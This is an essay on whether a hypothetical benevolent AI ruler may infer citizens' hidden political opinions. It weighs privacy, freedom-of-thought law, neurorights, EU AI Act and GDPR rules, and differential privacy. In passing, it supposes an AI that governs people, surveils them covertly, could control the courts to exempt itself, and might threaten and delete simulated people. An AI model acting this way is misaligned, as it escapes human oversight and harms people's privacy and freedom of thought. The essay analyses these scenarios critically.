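Even if an AI ruler used its readings only to learn how citizens feel, and never claimed that they amount to consent, people could still object that it had no business finding out. They might mean that the AI learned something a person chose to conceal, or that it took away her ability to disagree inwardly without risk. They might also mean that being watched makes people afraid to speak, read or meet freely, or that the AI treats a guess about someone as a fact about her.

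A dictator who hunts for opponents does all of this at once, so the objections are easier to tell apart in the case of a kind ruler who never punishes anyone.

### A ruler that never punishes

Suppose a woman wants the AI gone but has told nobody and keeps praising it. The AI correctly infers her opposition and does nothing except add one to a total.

An AI ruler that infers a citizen's hidden opinions has learned something she decided to keep from it, even if it doesn't hold them against her. If a lodger reads his landlady's diary and puts it back, she has a complaint against him even if he thinks no worse of her. *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* (Ogbogu, 2026) applies Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, in which the setting where people share information determines who else may have it. A patient can tell her doctor about an illness without agreeing that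 her employer may know. By the same reasoning, the AI does wrong if it uses what a citizen told her sister about food prices to infer what she thinks of the government. Companies that scan private messages can at least say that no human reads them, but an AI ruler can't use that defence, because the citizen is hiding her opinions from the AI itself.

Her safety is harder to assess. She used to be safe because the ruler couldn't find out what she thought, but now her safety depends on the ruler choosing not to act on what it knows. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that someone who lives at a master's mercy is unfree even if the master is kind. Someone else could also take power and use what the ruler has learned. Dutch officials recorded people's religion in population registers before the Second World War for ordinary administrative reasons, and the German occupiers then used the registers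 to find Jews.

Watching people can change their behaviour without any threat of punishment. *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI* (Saha, 2025) describes one of Saha's own studies, in which participants knew that researchers were monitoring their social media use. Some posted less often, expressed fewer emotions and tried to use more "appropriate" language, though the researchers had no power over them. A benevolent AI could avoid this effect by reading people secretly, but that would be a worse intrusion because they couldn't object or protect themselves.

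A kind ruler can also be wrong about someone. Suppose the AI marks a loyal citizen as an opponent and sends a counsellor to hear her grievances. If she says she has none, she can't clear up the mistake, because a frightened opponent would say the same. Such mistakes may fall more heavily on some groups. *Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021) cites a study in which some emotion-recognition software wrongly labelled black faces as angry twice as often as white ones. An AI with this bias that took anger as a sign of discontent would overcount opponents among black citizens, and might treat them with undeserved wariness.

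A ruler's kindness therefore reduces the danger of punishment but does much less about the other objections.

### The case for looking

Refusing to infer what people hide can also wrong them. If a patient with bruises says she fell, a good doctor who suspects her husband doesn't simply record a fall, because respecting her concealment could leave her exposed to whatever made her hide the truth.

Rulers who don't know what people are hiding can do enormous damage. Amartya Sen reports that during China's famine of 1958–61, the authorities at one point believed they had 100 million more tonnes of grain than they did. Local officials had exaggerated their harvests to impress Beijing, and there was no free press or opposition party to contradict them. Sen puts the deaths at close to 30 million. If an AI could have detected the despair behind the villagers' praise, privacy would have been a poor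 reason not to use it.

But the villagers needed the government to know that they were starving, and it could have learned this by checking granaries and weighing children, without knowing who opposed the Party. Even when a government needs to know how many people oppose it, a secret ballot or a well-protected survey would intrude less. The argument for reading attitudes is strongest if the government has offered these and people are too frightened to use them. An estimate could then give it a reason to change a policy or to hold a vote that someone else runs. The estimate would be a much weaker reason to keep a record on each citizen.

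People also conceal their attitudes for different reasons. A woman who hides her politics from her husband may be glad for the ruler to know them, while a neighbour may keep quiet because she considers her opinions private. If people stay silent because they fear the ruler, its first duty is presumably to remove that fear. Reading their attitudes would let the ruler learn what they think without making it safe for them to speak openly.

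### Freedom of thought in human rights law

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Lawyers distinguish the *forum internum*, a person's inner life, from the *forum externum*, where she speaks and acts. States may limit what people say and do for reasons such as public safety, but they may never interfere with freedom of thought, even in a public emergency.

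If inferring someone's attitude counts as interference with an absolute right, the good it would do can't justify it, even when the AI is used with good intentions, because an absolute right can't be weighed against benefits. The dispute is about what counts as interference.

Shaheed, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, made the first attempt within the UN system to set out comprehensively what the right to freedom of thought covers. He identified four possible elements. The first three would bar anyone from forcing people to reveal their thoughts, punishing them for their thoughts, or altering their thoughts by impermissible means such as coercion. The fourth would require states to provide conditions in which people can think freely, such as access to information.

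The first element is based on the UN Human Rights Committee's statement that "no one can be compelled to reveal his thoughts". A state may violate the second by punishing someone for a thought she never had, so it can't excuse the punishment by showing that its lie detector was unreliable.

An AI that silently infers attitudes and punishes nobody fits neither element well. It doesn't compel people to reveal their attitudes, since it works from what they do anyway. Shaheed lists surveillance that infers thought among the possible violations, but he largely reports the views of scholars and campaigners and doesn't settle the question. He also says that predictive systems do not reveal "actual" thoughts.

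It is also unclear what a thought is. The legal scholar Nita Farahany, whom Shaheed consulted, reserves the word for rich, substantive content, as distinct from emotions, inclinations and preferences. By that definition, an AI that inferred whether a citizen preferred another ruler might not have read a thought. Others reject the distinction, and Shaheed cites a European Court of Human Rights judgment to support the view that thoughts can include an intention to vote for a particular party.

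Some scholars go further and count diaries and search histories as part of a person's thinking. On that view, an AI ruler would have to leave many of the most revealing digital traces alone. One reason to hesitate is that a detective would also be barred from a murder suspect's search history. Shaheed points out that such records already have qualified protection under the right to privacy.

Courts have done little to resolve these questions. More than 100 national constitutions recognise freedom of thought, yet Shaheed quotes a description of it as "the only human right without any real application". The right clearly forbids a ruler from jailing people for inferred disloyalty, but it is much less clear that it forbids a benevolent ruler from finding out who is disloyal.

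### Should the mind have privacy rights of its own?

Some scholars want to fill this gap with new rights. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017). One is a right to mental privacy, which would protect information about people's brains from unauthorised access, including information they aren't conscious of. Farahany argues in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023) for a broader right to "cognitive liberty", which combines mental privacy with freedom of thought and control over one's own mind.

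They argue that the mind has been the one place where people could keep something from everyone else. People can control what they say and who sees into their homes, but not what their neurons do. If an observer can read brain activity directly, people have no way left to hide their opinions.

Neither proposal would make mental privacy absolute. Ienca and Andorno note that states can usually limit privacy rights for a good enough reason, and discuss whether a court might compel someone to provide brain data. Farahany likewise treats mental privacy as a right that other interests can sometimes outweigh. An AI ruler could claim that its interest in knowing whether people accept its rule outweighs their mental privacy.

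Critics doubt that protecting the brain requires new rights. In *Novel Neurorights* (2022), the legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz warns that adding rights too freely devalues existing ones, and that the proposals he examines exaggerate how special neuroscience is. Daniel Susser and Laura Cabrera argue that brain data raise much the same problems as other personal data, and that existing ideas about privacy can handle them. The evidence on political attitudes supports these critics for now. Facebook likes and Reddit forums have predicted people's politics fairly well, while brain decoders have produced mostly gibberish from free thought. A right that covered only neural data would still let a ruler use the online data that currently predict attitudes best.

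A right against all inference would be far too broad, though. People read one another's faces and guess at one another's opinions all day, and nobody could be a good friend without doing so. But friends can usually read each other about equally well, can't read millions of people at once, and mostly have little power over each other. An AI ruler could read millions of citizens at once, they couldn't read it nearly as well, and it would have great power over them.

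Governments have begun to protect mental privacy. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It calls for protecting mental privacy and also covers other data, such as eye movements, that can indicate mental states. This partly addresses the critics' concerns, but the recommendation isn't binding.

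### What European law forbids

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating inferred attitudes. Two bans in its AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, have applied since February 2025. The first prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The second prohibits systems that use biometric data, such as faces or voices, to categorise individuals and infer characteristics including their political opinions.

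Both bans have large gaps. The first stops an employer from using AI to read a worker's anger from her face, but it doesn't stop a government from doing the same to people at a rally. The second covers only biometric data, so it doesn't apply to inferences from posts or purchases. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, says it also doesn't bind law enforcement authorities. The Act words this exception more narrowly, as covering the labelling, filtering and categorising of biometric data in law enforcement. Even a narrow exception matters, because dissidents have most reason to fear the police. The Act also exempts systems that states use exclusively for national security.

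The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers more kinds of evidence. Article 9 prohibits processing "personal data revealing" political opinions, religious beliefs and other sensitive matters, with listed exceptions such as explicit consent.

The EU Court of Justice ruled in August 2022, in Case C-184/20, that Article 9 of the GDPR also covers data that can reveal sensitive information indirectly. The case began in Lithuania, when a man challenged his penalty for failing to file a declaration of interests. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains that Lithuanian law required these declarations from people who received public funds. They had to include the interests of a spouse or partner, and the authorities published them online. Readers could infer a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name. Matheson's *CJEU Expands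 Scope of "Special Category Data"* notes that the same reasoning extends to political views.

On that reading, an AI that inferred a citizen's opposition from her magazines would be handling sensitive data, just as if she had stated her views on a form. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) argue in *Are AI Systems Incompatible with Data Privacy?* that many systems already break the rule. They examined the social media platform X, whose Community Notes feature publishes fact-checks that people with differing views have rated helpful. To identify these, its algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings. They found that the estimates line up with standard political scales across 13 countries.

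Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a left–right dimension inside X's system for recommending accounts. Recommending accounts doesn't require knowing users' politics, but the system had apparently learned this dimension because politics helps to predict what users do. An AI ruler might learn citizens' political attitudes in the same way, without anyone intending it. If it learned to word its health advice so that each citizen would follow the advice, it could develop a detailed internal measure of who distrusts it.

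Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that if the law ignores such accidental profiles, companies can exploit them and deny that they profile anyone, but if it covers them, a vast family of AI systems becomes unlawful. No court has yet applied Article 9 that widely, and the law may be moving the other way. According to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, backed a new exception in October 2026 that would allow the processing of sensitive data to develop and operate AI systems, with added safeguards. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* says the exception is for sensitive data that end up in AI training sets, so it does not clearly allow companies to seek out people's political views.

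The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports much harsher criticism from the activist Max Schrems. A related change would presume that companies have a legitimate interest in using personal data for AI, and he calls this "digital expropriation". None of this is law yet. When the Council agreed on its text, the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, and the two must negotiate once it has.

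A separate set of amendments, to the AI Act, did pass in 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection* describes a provision that lets developers process sensitive data to check their systems for bias. Someone checking whether an AI mislabels a minority as disloyal has to know who belongs to that minority, so protecting people from bias can require more of the data that make surveillance possible.

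Most of these rules concern which data an organisation may use. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed in 2019 that the law should also govern what the organisation infers from the data. Their *right to reasonable inferences* would apply to high-risk inferences, such as those that invade privacy, or those that are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Before making such an inference, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the purpose, and whether the data and methods are reliable. People could then challenge the inference.

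An AI ruler that inferred loyalty would struggle to show that its inferences were reliable, because it has no ground truth for people who hide their views. Better evidence would make reliability easier to show but the intrusion worse. If the inferences were perfectly accurate, nobody could keep an opinion private. Any limit would then depend entirely on the requirement that the data be an acceptable basis for the inference, and people who disagree about mental privacy will disagree about what is acceptable.

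All these laws also presuppose a court that can overrule whoever breaks them. An AI that controlled the courts could write itself an exception.

### Opting in, counting only shares, and deleting

The AI could instead read only volunteers' attitudes. Suppose 1,000 citizens include 600 supporters and 400 opponents, and 70 per cent of the supporters but only 30 per cent of the opponents opt in. The AI would find 120 opponents among 540 volunteers and might report 22 per cent opposition when the true figure is 40 per cent.

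Opting in also exposes those who refuse. Of the 460 citizens who stay out, 280 are opponents, so learning that someone refused raises the probability that they are an opponent from 40 to 61 per cent. The AI can also learn from the volunteers' data which habits go with opposition, and could then look for those habits in everyone else. Ogbogu makes the same point about privacy law in general, which relies on each person controlling her own records even though other people's records can reveal information about her.

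A promise to estimate only national shares does more good, since the AI would then have no list to misuse or lose. It could also read only a random sample of a few thousand people, though those people would still have the landlady's complaint. Published shares can expose individuals, too. If the AI reports 50 opponents in a small town, and 49 after one man moves away, his old neighbours know he was an opponent. And if it reports that everyone in a village is an opponent, it reveals what each villager thinks.

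Deleting records limits what a later ruler could inherit. The Dutch registers would have been harmless if someone had burned them in time. But an AI that has learned from people's records still keeps what it learned after deleting them. Ogbogu notes that models store information across their internal workings rather than as separate entries, and that attempts to remove a fact often leave recoverable traces. Even if the AI erased its conclusions about a citizen, it could reach them again from her next week of messages.

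Engineers might be able to remove a model's ability to infer politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took the left–right dimension out of their reconstruction of X's recommender, and its recommendations became more politically diverse without becoming less relevant. To find that dimension, though, they had used the inferred politics of many users. They suggest that developers could avoid this by training a model until it can't predict the leanings of well-known politicians. That seems promising for a company that doesn't want to know its users' politics, but it does little to stop a ruler who wants to know them.

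### What randomised answers can protect

*Differential privacy* adds random noise to data so that nobody can learn much about any one person from the result. It guarantees this mathematically, whereas the other safeguards depend on promises. Shaheed recommends that technology companies build differential privacy into their systems.

Randomised response, the survey method that uses dice, is a simple example. In a version with coins, the researcher asks a citizen whether she supports or opposes the ruler, and the citizen flips a coin where nobody else can see. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she flips again and says "oppose" for heads and "support" for tails, whatever she thinks. Her answer therefore matches her real view with probability 1/2 + 1/4, or 3/4.

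An opponent says "oppose" 75 per cent of the time and a supporter says it 25 per cent of the time, so the answer is three times as likely to come from an opponent. "Support" is likewise three times as likely to come from a supporter. A method is *ε-differentially private* (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for every possible report,

probability of the report given one true answer ≤ e^ε × probability of the report given the other

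Here e is about 2.718. The largest ratio is 3, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. A smaller ε means stronger protection. At zero, both groups would answer identically, so the survey would reveal nothing. The earlier version with a die has a ratio of 5 and an ε of about 1.6, so it protects people less.

The ruler can still estimate the overall share of opponents. If a share *q* of people say "oppose", the true share of opponents is 2*q* − 1/2, so 40 per cent saying "oppose" means that 30 per cent are opponents. With 2,000 respondents the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, roughly half that of a list experiment of the same size. With a million it is about 0.2 points. An AI could use this method to estimate the national figure precisely without learning what any one citizen thought.

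The guarantee weakens if the AI keeps asking. Suppose it asks the same woman ten times, she flips new coins each time, and she says "oppose" eight times and "support" twice. Those answers are 729 (3^6) times as likely from an opponent as from a supporter. If 5 per cent of citizens are opponents, the probability that she is one rises to 97 per cent. She can prevent this by repeating her first answer each time. Google used a similar technique when it collected statistics from its Chrome browser.

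Differential privacy limits what an answer adds to the observer's knowledge. It puts no limit on what the observer knows already.

| Probability that she is an opponent before she answers | After she says "oppose" | After she says "support" |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 2% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 97% |

In the first row, the AI has only the share of opponents in the population to work from, and her view is still far from certain after she answers. In the last row, it has already read her messages and tracked her movements around the city. The coins randomize her answer just as much as before, but the AI can infer that she is almost certainly an opponent whatever she says.

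The coins protect her because she knows the true answer and can disguise it before the AI receives anything. She can't do this with her route to work or her tone of voice, which the AI's cameras and microphones pick up undisguised. The AI could add noise to its totals before publishing them. With ε at ln 3, the noise would typically change a count of opponents by about one person. That would protect the man who left the small town, and the count would lose almost no accuracy. But it would hide him from his neighbours and not from the AI, which has the exact figures.

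Differential privacy also doesn't stop the AI from learning about groups. If protected surveys show that most readers of a certain magazine are opponents, someone who reads it comes under suspicion even if she never answered a survey.

Saha suggests AI systems that run on people's own devices and keep their data there. A device that added noise before sending anything out could protect messages and searches the way the coins protect a survey answer, provided that the ruler controlled neither the device nor the network. If an AI already observes someone everywhere, the only real protection is for it to observe less, for example by keeping its sensors out of homes and leaving private messages encrypted. Citizens can check for a camera in the kitchen much more easily than they can check what an AI has concluded about them.

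### Simulated citizens

A sufficiently advanced AI might try to find out what a citizen thinks without observing her further, by running a detailed simulation of her and questioning it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worries that such a simulation might itself be conscious and have moral status. He calls mistreating such minds "mind crime". To predict how people would behave under threat, an AI might threaten simulations of them and delete each one once it had its answer.

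If an AI tested 100 wordings of a question on eight billion simulated people, using a new simulation for each wording and each person, it would create 800 billion simulations. None would have agreed to the interview, and they would have no privacy, since the AI could inspect every part of their minds.

There is little reason to worry that today's digital twins are people who could be wronged, since they only imitate someone's answers rather than the workings of her brain. Philosophers also disagree about whether any simulation could be conscious. Even a far more capable AI might not need that much detail to predict a yes or a no, just as a forecaster can predict rain without modelling every droplet. But the most accurate way to read people's attitudes might also be the most likely to create a new person who could be wronged. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would require an AI to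 model what people would want. In 2008 he suggested that the AI would first need a test that could certify that a model was not a person, but nobody has devised one.
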